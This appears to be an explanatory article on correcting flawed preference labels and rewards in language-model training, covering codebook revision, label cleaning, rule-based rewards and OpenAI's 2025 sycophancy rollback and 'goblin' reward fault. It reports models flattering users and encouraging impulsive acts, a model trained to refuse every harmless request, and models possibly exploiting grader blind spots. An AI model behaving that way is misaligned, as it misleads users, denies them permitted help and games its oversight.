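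The three people who revised the codebook then judged the same texts again, so some of the improvement may come from thinking through the difficult cases together or from reading the texts a second time. No comparison group judged the texts twice under the old codebook. The models' results make it more likely that the wording itself helped, because the models were not involved in the revision and several still reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the researchers.

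Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, both small models from 2024, did worse with the new codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble applying its more complex instructions. A developer who uses a small, cheap judge to label large amounts of data should therefore test every revision on that judge, even if the new text works better for people and larger models.

The study does not show how well the revision would work for ordinary annotators. The researchers also recruited 165 people online to label a selection of easy and difficult texts. These crowd workers agreed with the researchers less often than the recent models did.

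### Asking experts about the cases that divide models

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines how experts can best spend a few hours on a revision. It draws on a project in which two mathematics education experts had developed a codebook for transcripts of tutoring sessions. The codebook defined 29 kinds of tutoring move, and a tutor's remark could also belong to none of them. Over six months, the experts met weekly to compare labels, settle disagreements and revise the codebook. Each estimated that the whole project had taken about 300 hours.

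The researchers returned to the earliest version of the codebook and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 remarks. They then measured how much the models disagreed about each remark with a formula called normalised vote entropy:

D = −(Σ p_c log₂ p_c) / log₂ n

p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when they all choose different ones. Suppose three of the six models choose one label, two choose another and the last chooses a third. The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so the sum in the formula is 1.46. Dividing by log₂ 6, which is 2.58, gives a D of 0.56. If five models agree and one differs, D is 0.25.

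Preference pairs need a different scale because annotators have only two possible answers. If six models split three against three, the pair would score just 0.39, even though an even split is the most disagreement two answers allow. Dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of possible labels, instead of the logarithm of the number of models, would give that pair a score of 1.

He and colleagues used the disputed remarks to compare three kinds of expert input. In the first, the experts edited a language model's proposed changes to the codebook. In the second, they answered a model's questions about the rules, such as how to distinguish two similar moves. In the third, each expert read 60 disputed remarks in context, labelled them and wrote down the reason for each label, without seeing the six models' labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook from the experts' answers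 or from their labels and reasons.

To test each version, the researchers had the six models apply it to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled during the original project. They then combined the models' answers and counted how often the result matched the experts' label.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Model's revision without experts | none | 53.1% |
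| Model's revision, edited by experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Revision from experts' answers to questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Revision from experts' labels and reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | about 300 hours, including annotation | 57.8% |

The model's unaided revision probably failed because the disputed remarks showed where the boundary between two labels was unclear, but not where the experts would draw it. Editing the model's proposals didn't help much either. When the experts labelled the remarks themselves, they had to decide every case, and the model could turn those decisions into rules. The study did not test labels without reasons, so it can't show how much the written reasons contributed.

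Most of the improvement came on the labels where the models had disagreed most. On the ten labels with the most disagreement, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken labels, rose from 0.30 with the earliest codebook to 0.57 with the revision based on labels and reasons. The experts' revision reached 0.43. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, the earliest codebook already scored 0.66, and the best revision reached 0.73.

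The experts did the three hours of exercises after finishing the six-month project, so their labels and reasons drew on what they had learned from it. The results therefore do not mean that the exercises can replace the project. The experts also completed the labelling exercise last, after practising on the other two. A language model wrote the best codebook and language models applied it, whereas the experts had written theirs for people. Part of the gap between 57.8% and 64.9% may therefore reflect wording that suits models better. The study covered one project and two experts, and the label set hardly changed.

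The two experts rated answering questions the most demanding of the three exercises, but also the best at raising distinctions they had not considered. A team that is still working out what it wants may benefit more from such questions than from a slightly more accurate first draft.

Like the reward-model checks described earlier, this way of choosing cases misses errors that all the models share, because D is 0 in those cases. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people label a small random sample before turning to the texts on which the models disagree, which gives experts some chance of finding such an error.

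Neither study trained a model on the new labels. Their results show that clearer instructions can improve agreement with the people who set the standard, but not how much that would change a chatbot's behaviour. Both studies also looked at classifying single texts, whereas someone judging a preference pair often has to compare two answers and weigh several qualities against each other.

### Agreement without validity

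A developer can raise agreement by replacing a difficult judgement with a mechanical rule. Nakamura and colleagues give the example of counting a keyword. Anyone can repeat the count exactly, but it may not measure the intended concept. A guideline against flattery could tell annotators to reject the answer that contains praise. They would agree almost perfectly, but they would also reject an answer that truthfully tells the café owner the budget is sound.

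Reinforcement learning would amplify this mistake just as it amplifies a bias towards flattery. Suppose annotators follow the rule so reliably that they choose the answer with praise in only 5% of otherwise equal pairs. The reward for praise is then ln(0.05 / 0.95), or about −2.9. Even with a fairly large KL weight of 0.2, full optimisation would divide the odds of praise by more than two million. A vague guideline would have produced a weaker and less consistent penalty, so a clear but wrong rule can do more damage than an unclear one.

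Forcing every unclear case into one category also increases agreement but makes the labels less valid. Nakamura and colleagues suggest marking such cases as ambiguous and calculating a range. If 30 of 1,000 answers clearly flatter the user and another 20 are borderline, the rate of flattery is between 3% and 5%. If the next model has 25 clear cases and 15 borderline ones, its range is 2.5% to 4%. The ranges overlap, so the developer can't yet claim that the new model flatters less. When annotators label preference pairs, the developer can similarly let them record a tie or say that the guideline does not settle the case.

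### The cost of each new rule

The easiest response to a bad label is to add a rule about that case, but the rule may not suit other cases. Papers by Shankar and colleagues and by He and colleagues both cite earlier work in which people with little experience of writing prompts drew general conclusions from single failures. The paper by He and colleagues also cites an experiment in which 20 people repeatedly revised instructions for an LLM annotator without correct labels to check against. After at least four rounds, only nine of them had improved the annotator's accuracy.

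Small errors in individual rules can add up. Suppose a guideline has gained 40 rules, each written in response to one bad label, and each rule wrongly applies to 0.5% of other pairs. If these errors are independent, at least one rule wrongly applies to about 18% of all pairs. There are also 780 combinations of two rules that could conflict. These numbers are invented, and neither study tracked a guideline for long enough to measure how such errors accumulate.

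Some of He and colleagues' results support looking for a pattern before writing a rule. When the model revised the codebook using the experts' answers and the raw disputed remarks, accuracy was 55.2%. Accuracy rose to 58.0% when a description of recurring confusions replaced the remarks, and to 60.5% when the model could also revise the entries for other labels that the questions and answers mentioned. Changing one definition often affects related ones, so adding a rule to a single entry can make it inconsistent with the rest of the codebook. These differences come from one project and may not hold elsewhere.

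Before adopting a new rule, the developer can test it on cases that earlier amendments resolved and on a random sample of ordinary pairs. The old cases show whether the rule undoes a previous correction. In the random sample, the developer can count how many labels change and have experts review those pairs. If a rule against flattery changes many labels on questions about cooking or spreadsheets, it is probably too broad.

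Longer guidelines also take more effort to apply. The direct evidence in these studies is that the two small models did worse with Nakamura and colleagues' revised codebook, and newer judges may handle much longer texts. People still have to remember the relevant passage while comparing two answers, often under time pressure. The developer can make this easier by asking separate, concrete questions, as OpenAI did when it dropped the question about potential harm. Rule-based rewards go further by having an AI grader check short written rules one at a time.

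Some of the standard may never be written into the guidelines. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers that they would learn to balance the different qualities of a summary through practice and feedback. That can work for a stable team in regular contact with the researchers, but new annotators need the same training, and an LLM judge that receives only the written instructions will miss what the labellers learned in conversation. Examples with explanations can convey some of that knowledge.

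A good rule can fail to influence training. OpenAI's Model Spec already advised against sycophancy when the company released its April 2025 update, but the update's reward signals favoured agreeable answers.

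## Repairing the labels and the reward

In one OpenAI experiment, annotators ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was no help to users in other countries. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how annotators fall back on their own assumptions when instructions are too vague. It adds that fixing this often means relabelling data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

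The new wording may need only a sentence, such as an instruction to prefer answers that work wherever the user lives. But the old labels still favour the American number, and the next reward model will learn from them. The developer has several options:

- Relabel: annotators judge the affected pairs again under the new wording.
- Remove: the developer deletes the suspect pairs.
- Flip: the developer swaps the winner and the loser without asking anyone.
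- Down-weight: the pairs stay in the data but count for less in training.
- Add counterexamples: the developer adds new pairs in which the answer with the American number loses.
- Move the rule out of the labels: the developer leaves the data alone and adds a separate penalty to the reward.

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, the only difference is that one answer gives the number and the other doesn't, and that 700 labels favour the answer that gives it. The new guideline would reverse all 700 labels, but the developer's check finds only half of them. The table shows the reward that a reward model would then learn to assign for giving the number, calculated with the log-odds formula from earlier.

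| Treatment | Labels for the number | Labels against | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | +0.85 |
| Count the 350 at half weight | 525 | 300 | +0.56 |
| Remove the 350 | 350 | 300 | +0.15 |
| Add 350 counterexamples | 700 | 650 | +0.07 |
| Relabel the 350, with 90% following the rule | 385 | 615 | −0.47 |
| Flip the 350 | 350 | 650 | −0.62 |

Even a remaining reward of 0.15 would multiply the odds of the American number by about 22 under full optimisation with a KL weight of 0.05.

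The table assumes that every label the check finds is wrong, but of the labels that Min and colleagues' influence scores flagged, 47 were wrong and 38 right. If the developer leaves them in, wrong labels outnumber right ones by nine. Removing them eliminates that difference, and flipping them makes right labels outnumber wrong ones by nine. By this count, flipping beats removal whenever more of the flagged labels are wrong than right. In experiments on whole datasets, however, removal has mostly done better than flipping.

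### Removing and flipping suspect labels

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic methods of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, then trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data, first to imitate the chosen answers and then on the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO skips the reward model and directly makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers.

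Some methods flag a label when GPT-4o scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, and others flag it when most or all of six public reward models do. The rest use measures such as the complexity of the prompt. The table gives the average score of the trained model's answers for some of the methods. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Treatment of flagged pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
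|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Most of six models disagree: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six models disagree: flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six models disagree: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six models disagree: flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o disagrees: flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

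Of the 13 methods, only removing pairs by majority vote raised the score on all four datasets. GPT-4o also judged the resulting model's answers at least as good as those of the model trained on uncleaned data on 65–77% of test prompts. Because ties count as successes, two equally good models would score above 50%.

Five ways of flagging labels were each tested in two versions, one that removed the flagged labels and one that flipped them. Across four datasets, removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. But cleaning lowered the average score in 30 of the 52 cases covering all 13 methods and four datasets, and flipping by majority vote halved the score on PKU-SafeRLHF.

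The simple vote count assumes that one answer in each pair is better, but in many flagged pairs neither is. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions that supplied no product data. The answers tended to be generic or invented. Flipping the label on such a pair trains the model to imitate the other poor answer, while removing the pair takes both answers out of training. When a label is plainly wrong, flipping can work better. On HH-RLHF, flipping the labels that all six models rejected gave a higher score than removing them, and people who rechecked a similar group of labels had found many clear mistakes.

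It is hard to explain why removing the labels that all six models reject from PKU-SafeRLHF cut the score to 3.27, while removing those that most of them reject, a larger group that includes the first, raised it to 8.48. The benchmark gives one figure for each combination, with no spread across repeated runs, so chance in training may account for some of the differences. Majority-vote removal held up reasonably well with other base models. Across five models and the four datasets, it raised the score in 15 of 20 cases.

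The scores may also overstate the benefit, because the reward models that voted are not independent of the one that scored the results. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that 16 of the 20 leading models on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, shared a base model or very similar training data. Yeh and Li chose their voters from that leaderboard, and the scoring model is related to several of them. If these models all tend to rate long answers higher, cleaning would strengthen that tendency and the results would score higher because of it.

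Yeh and Li estimate that GPT-4o could check all of HH-RLHF for about $350, and that the six reward models could do it in under six hours on four high-end graphics processors. But neither check applies a new guideline. The reward models would reject the hotline labels only if they already gave lower scores to responses with American phone numbers. A developer who wants to correct those pairs needs people to relabel them, or an LLM judge with the new wording in its instructions.

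### Giving labels different weights

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, propose a gentler treatment than removal or flipping. Each label gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability of the recorded label becomes

½ + (w − ½)m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the model's own preference agrees with the label. When w is 1, this is ordinary DPO. When w is ½, the label has no effect, and when w is 0 it counts as its opposite.

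The program sets the weights automatically. The model first trains normally, and the program then lowers the weight of labels that clearly conflict with the model's predictions. A penalty keeps every other label's weight at exactly 1. Training continues with the new weights, and the program updates them again.

Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on each version of the data. They used a reward model to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the two were equally good. The win rate with ordinary DPO fell from 45.9% at 10% flips to 34.5% at 30%, while with reliability weights it stayed between 53.4% and 55.1%.

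Finding the flipped labels probably wasn't the main reason for this success. The program lowered the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the others. A rival method, PLC-DPO, had almost the same average win rate (54.0%, against 54.1%), although it was no better than chance at choosing flipped labels to correct. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped. Perhaps the original data contained enough errors for both methods to help, or perhaps training less hard on labels that the model contradicts is useful in general.

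A single label also carries limited information about whether it is wrong. Suppose we knew the true reward gap d between two answers, and a sound label and a flipped one were equally likely beforehand. Luo and colleagues prove that the best possible guess about which it is would still be wrong with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

For the café answers, with a gap of 1.1, that is 25%, and it falls to 5% when the gap is 3. So reweighting can correct obvious mistakes but not those in close pairs.

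The method also does little against systematic errors. In simulations with known preferences, Luo and colleagues tied the flips to an irrelevant feature of the answers. Ordinary DPO then had an error of 0.591 in the direction of the preferences it learned. Reliability weights lowered this only to 0.566, while training on correct labels gave 0.153. A model that has learned a shared bias will predict the biased labels, so the program will leave their weights at 1.

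### Relabelling where the reward model fails

People can apply a new rule that the old labels don't reflect, but relabelling a whole dataset costs too much to do often. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to select which pairs people should label. GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and the reward model is trained on those labels. The method then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.

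GPT-4o's labels are mostly right where the reward model strongly agrees with them. At the other end of the ranking, where the reward model firmly contradicts the labels, the program flips them automatically. People label pairs ranked just above that group. A new reward model then trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more influence, and on the GPT-4o labels that look most reliable. This cycle continues for several rounds.

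Xu and colleagues tested this on a quarter of HH-RLHF and a quarter of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. They took the human labels from the existing datasets. On HH-RLHF, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. For a dataset with as many training pairs as HH-RLHF, 6% is about 9,600 labels.

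They then used the reward model to relabel each full dataset and trained a language model on the relabelled data with DPO. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
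| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Labelling randomly chosen examples was much less effective than labelling the same number of targeted ones. But targeting alone was not enough, because a few hundred corrected labels have little effect if thousands of similar wrong ones remain in the data. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.8% over five rounds when human labels were not repeated and doubtful GPT-4o labels were kept. It reached 87.7% when the human labels were repeated and the doubtful GPT-4o labels were removed.

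The accuracy figures measure agreement with the original labels, including their mistakes. A reward model trained on the fully relabelled HH-RLHF data agreed with 91.8% of the test labels. If Wu's estimate that 10–15% of HH-RLHF labels are wrong also holds for this test set, a perfect judge would agree with only 85–90%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning mistakes that the annotators shared.

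Liu and colleagues used a similar loop to build the data for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. They tested each new reward model on pairs that people had checked, then retrieved similar unverified pairs, with more for those it handled worse. If the model gave the human choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a p of 0.75 brought in two. Several LLMs then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million labelled pairs.

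In a test of the first round, labelling by LLMs alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Adding the human-labelled examples raised the score by another 0.9 points, and having people do the labelling raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model.

A further experiment varied the help annotators received. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With a description of the task and a short guideline written by an LLM for that pair, they raised it to 72.1. When they could also use search engines and AI assistants under a strict protocol, the score reached 74.2. A developer with money for only a few thousand labels may therefore do better to spend more on each label than to buy more.

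Liu and colleagues' method of selecting pairs would suit the hotline problem. Experts could label 200 pairs under the new guideline, and the current reward model would get many of them wrong. Those mistakes would then help locate similar pairs in the old data. Xu and colleagues' ranking would find the fault only if the LLM's instructions already included the new rule, because otherwise the LLM and the reward model might both favour the American number.

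Liu and colleagues also had more success with flipping than Yeh and Li. They discarded 14 million of their 40 million pairs, then flipped labels in the discarded pool and returned pairs from it to the training data. Their best reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. The results probably differ partly because a reward model only compares answers, whereas the language models in PrefCleanBench also imitated the chosen ones. The checks used to discard pairs also drew on human labels. However, Liu and colleagues warn that they did not verify the flipped pairs.

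### Adding counterexamples

A developer can keep the old labels and add pairs that teach the opposite preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this by training reward models on new pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to exaggerate one of the five traits it had measured, such as jargon or vagueness.

The extra training had a modest effect. Across the five traits, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of test pairs to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the answer with the trait fell more, from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench hardly changed, so the extra pairs did little damage to the models' other judgements.

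Adding too many counterexamples can reverse a bias instead of removing it. If 1,000 otherwise equal pairs favour jargon by 544 to 456, adding 88 counterexamples restores the balance, but adding 1,000 would produce a strong penalty for jargon, even in answers to specialists who need it. Real pairs are not otherwise equal, so a developer has to measure the reward model's preference after adding each batch.

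OpenAI needed counterexamples to correct a much larger fault in its rule-based rewards project. Annotators had rated answers to unsafe requests and to harmless ones that sounded unsafe, and the first model trained on their ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data had a bad refusal among their answers, so the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety data caused this fault even though it made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

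The annotators may not have made any wrong judgements. Their instructions asked for varied answers but didn't specify how many should be refusals. The researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. After retraining, the largest model still refused about 15% of the harmless requests. Relabelling the original answers would not have solved this problem, because the data lacked comparisons between refusals and better answers to harmless prompts.

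### Moving a rule into the reward

Mu and colleagues wanted to change how the model responded to unsafe requests without teaching each rule through thousands of labels. They split OpenAI's policy into 21 propositions, short statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer criticises the user's morals". Each type of request had its own list of desired and undesired propositions.

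An AI grader reads the prompt, the answer and a description of one proposition, and estimates the probability that the proposition is true. Mu and colleagues found that language models were more accurate at judging such narrow questions than at applying a whole policy at once. The program also combines the probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from ideal to containing forbidden content. Both sets of probabilities are the answer's features.

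The total reward is

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness, each φ is a feature and each w is its weight. A refusal to an unsafe request has 20 features, a sympathetic reply to someone considering self-harm has 23, and an answer to a harmless request has 18.

To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The policy determined their correct order. For each pair of answers that should rank differently, fitting tries to reduce

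max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model scores an answer with the American hotline at 1.4 and a suitable answer without it at 1.0. The grader gives probabilities of 0.97 and 0.04, respectively, that these answers provide outside resources. With a weight of −0.9 for that proposition, the totals become 0.53 and 0.96. The better answer now leads, but only by 0.44, so if this were the only pair, fitting would continue until the weight reached about −1.5.

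The OpenAI rules included a proposition about providing resources, which they counted as undesirable in replies to people considering self-harm. One published example shows an answer marked down for containing a US hotline. The rule corrects the original fault but is broader than necessary, since it also discourages giving a number that would work in the user's own country.

This method needed human labels for only 518 answers: 268 to harmless requests, 132 to requests the model should refuse outright and 118 to requests that needed a sympathetic refusal. The researchers marked which propositions were true of each answer, then adjusted the grader's instructions until its output matched these labels well enough. The count doesn't include the work of writing the policy.

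They compared the method with ordinary RLHF using ratings from annotators with several months' experience of similar work. Researchers then judged the largest models' answers without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With annotators' safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
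| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between preventing unsafe answers and avoiding needless refusals, but the model trained on annotators' ratings was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found unsafe content in 0.2% of that model's answers, compared with about 4% for the model trained with rule-based rewards. A developer who cared much more about preventing unsafe answers might choose the annotators' ratings.

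In another comparison, closer to the problem of old labels, the researchers trained a smaller model with a reward model that had learned from outdated safety data. When they added the rule-based reward without changing the old labels, a combined score for safety and avoiding needless refusals rose from 87.7 to 94.2 out of 100.

### Why a rule is quicker to change

Suppose the developer decides that local hotline numbers are acceptable after all. With rule-based rewards, researchers rewrite the proposition, run the grader on their hand-labelled answers, look at its mistakes and adjust the wording again. They may have to label some new answers, because the old labels followed the old definition. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and the new rule then applies to every answer the model writes during training.

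When the instructions for preference labels change, the developer has to explain the change to annotators, check a sample of their work and relabel or discard the old pairs. Mu and colleagues describe weekly reviews to find gaps in the instructions. Correcting the instructions improves only later labels, and the developer may not discover a fault until reinforcement learning has finished.

The developer still has to do that training run after changing the rule. They also have to replace any example answers that follow the old rule, because the model imitates them before reinforcement learning starts. The old preference data still contains the fault, so if a later team reuses the reward model without the rule, training will favour the American number again. A rule is a good quick repair, but the developer should also correct the labels if other projects will use them.

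The same approach can correct faults unrelated to safety. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has also changed its reward to correct its model. But the method works best when a rule is easy to check. Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to apply to subjective qualities, such as an essay's coherence, and suggest using human preference data for those and rules for specific requirements.

### Errors in the grader

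An AI grader applies the same instructions every time, so its mistakes tend to be systematic. If it penalizes any mention of a doctor as a referral to outside resources, the policy may learn to stop recommending doctors.

Larger graders were much more accurate. On the hand-labelled answers, the smallest model averaged 44% accuracy, the next two 68% and 75%, and the largest 94%. The largest was still right only 83% of the time about whether an answer fully complied with a request, and the second-largest was right only 29% of the time about whether an answer stated that it could not help. If the second-largest model's false positive and false negative rates on that question were equal, J, the measure from *Rate or Fate?*, would be −0.42, and training directly on its verdicts would favour the wrong answers.

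Fitting the weights can compensate for some grader errors. If a grader consistently judges one proposition backwards, fitting can give that proposition's weight the opposite sign. With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in at most about 1.5% of comparisons. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers had used the same rules, along with other filters, to select the answers for those comparisons, which made answers that confused the grader less likely to be included.

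The policy will also write answers unlike any in the hand-labelled set, especially once it starts to gain reward from the grader's mistakes. Developers therefore need people to check new high-scoring answers during training and add them to the hand-labelled set.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

The 2024 method uses the same propositions for every request of a given type. More recent work also uses rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular prompt. For the café budget, a rubric might require the answer to mention the missing rent and to avoid calling the plan complete. A general rule against flattery would catch an answer that called the plan complete, but not one that failed to mention the rent.

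Liu and colleagues compared their reward models with LMUnit, a model that checks answers against such criteria. On the second version of RewardBench, the larger LMUnit model averaged 82.1, ahead of most of the other models tested but behind their main 8-billion-parameter model, at 84.1. LMUnit did better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) and on questions with several equally good answers (90.1 against 81.2). It did worse on following precise instructions (54.4 against 66.2), which is surprising for a method built around explicit criteria. LMUnit was about nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

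Rubrics can also guide human annotators. The short guidelines in Liu and colleagues' experiment were a kind of rubric, and they increased the gain from human labelling from 0.4 to 1.1 points. But an LLM wrote those guidelines. If the LLM treats encouragement as a requirement for every good answer, it will put that criterion into thousands of rubrics, and annotators who follow them carefully will reproduce the bias.

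Separate rubrics also make a shared mistake harder to correct. A developer can change one general proposition about hotline numbers in a single place, but 10,000 prompts may have 10,000 lists of criteria. An LLM can rewrite them all from a central guideline if the developer has recorded which part of the guideline each criterion came from. Without that record, someone has to search the rubrics for every wording of the old rule.

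## Three corrections, dated step by step

A corrected label or reward affects users only after the developer trains a model with it and releases that model. OpenAI has described two such corrections in some detail, one of flattery and one of references to goblins, and Cursor has described a third in its coding model. Both companies chose what to disclose, and outsiders can check little of it. All three faults began with reward signals that favoured the wrong behaviour, not with annotators choosing the wrong answer. The cases therefore provide dates for correcting a reward, but not for rewriting a guideline and relabelling the data.

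### GPT-4o and flattery, April to August 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update combined several changes that the company had tested separately. They involved fresher data, ChatGPT's memory of its users, and user feedback, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not explain what the primary signal measured.

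The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some testers had sensed a problem, but they worried more about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good scores on its standard tests and an A/B test in which users liked the model, and decided to release it.

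Staff then watched early use and feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults, and it ended about five days after the rollout began.

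In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A longer account soon followed, on 2 May, and described the additional reward signal. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI changed its release process rather than its written rules. It added tests for sycophancy and made behavioural faults grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

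The rollback left any sycophancy in the older version in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August 2025, describes a correction made through training. OpenAI took conversations resembling ChatGPT's real traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. It considered this more effective than revising the system prompt, though that is easier to do.

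On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). The faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052, and the slower one, which reasons before answering, scored 0.040. In random samples of answers from early A/B tests, OpenAI found that sycophancy was 69% less common with the faster model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users. The improvement in real use was therefore about as large as the faster model's 64% improvement on the fixed messages.

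The baseline was a later GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show how much better GPT-5 was than the update OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI also did not publish the rates behind the two percentages. A fall of 69% could mean from 10% of answers to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI did not say whether the grader that supplied the reward also scored the tests. If it did, the model could have improved partly by learning what that grader fails to detect.

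GPT-5's system card appeared 102 days after OpenAI recognised the fault. The correction may have taken much less time, since it had to wait for the rest of a new generation of models. The reward signal could have been ready weeks earlier, but OpenAI gave no date for it.

The withdrawn April update had also reinforced users' negative emotions, and this part of the fault took longer to address. In August, OpenAI was still looking for reliable ways to measure emotional dependency and distress, partly because such conversations seemed to be rare. On 3 October, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it released another version of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI reported that this work had cut responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. That figure covers responses to people in distress, a separate problem that overlaps with sycophancy.

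Sycophancy persisted a year later. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 390 conversations designed to draw it out. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. These rates can't be compared with OpenAI's scores, because the conversations, graders and definitions differ. Of the cited failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, which suggests that testing only first replies would miss most of them.

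*FIGS* also tested a quick fix similar to the one OpenAI tried on the Sunday night. A system prompt telling the model to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but in seven of them it significantly increased the opposite failure, withholding validation the user deserved. Just over half of these new failures were severe. OpenAI published no measurements of its own prompt change, so we don't know whether ChatGPT became colder for the day or two before the rollback finished.

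### The goblins, November 2025 to April 2026

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy for the model. Its system prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained the model to play this part with the reward signal that, according to its later audit, favoured creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when its check for verbal tics showed that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time. A single "goblin" in an answer can be charming, and the word was still rare.

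OpenAI and its users saw a larger increase in such mentions with GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of release dates. This time the company broke the mentions down by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which led OpenAI to the reward signal about four months after it had first counted the words.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March. If all its users switched to settings where goblins came up at the average rate for the rest of ChatGPT, total goblin mentions should have dropped by about two-thirds without any new training. OpenAI's chart of GPT-5.4's answers shows a drop, which the company attributes to the withdrawal. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but did not publish the dates of these changes.

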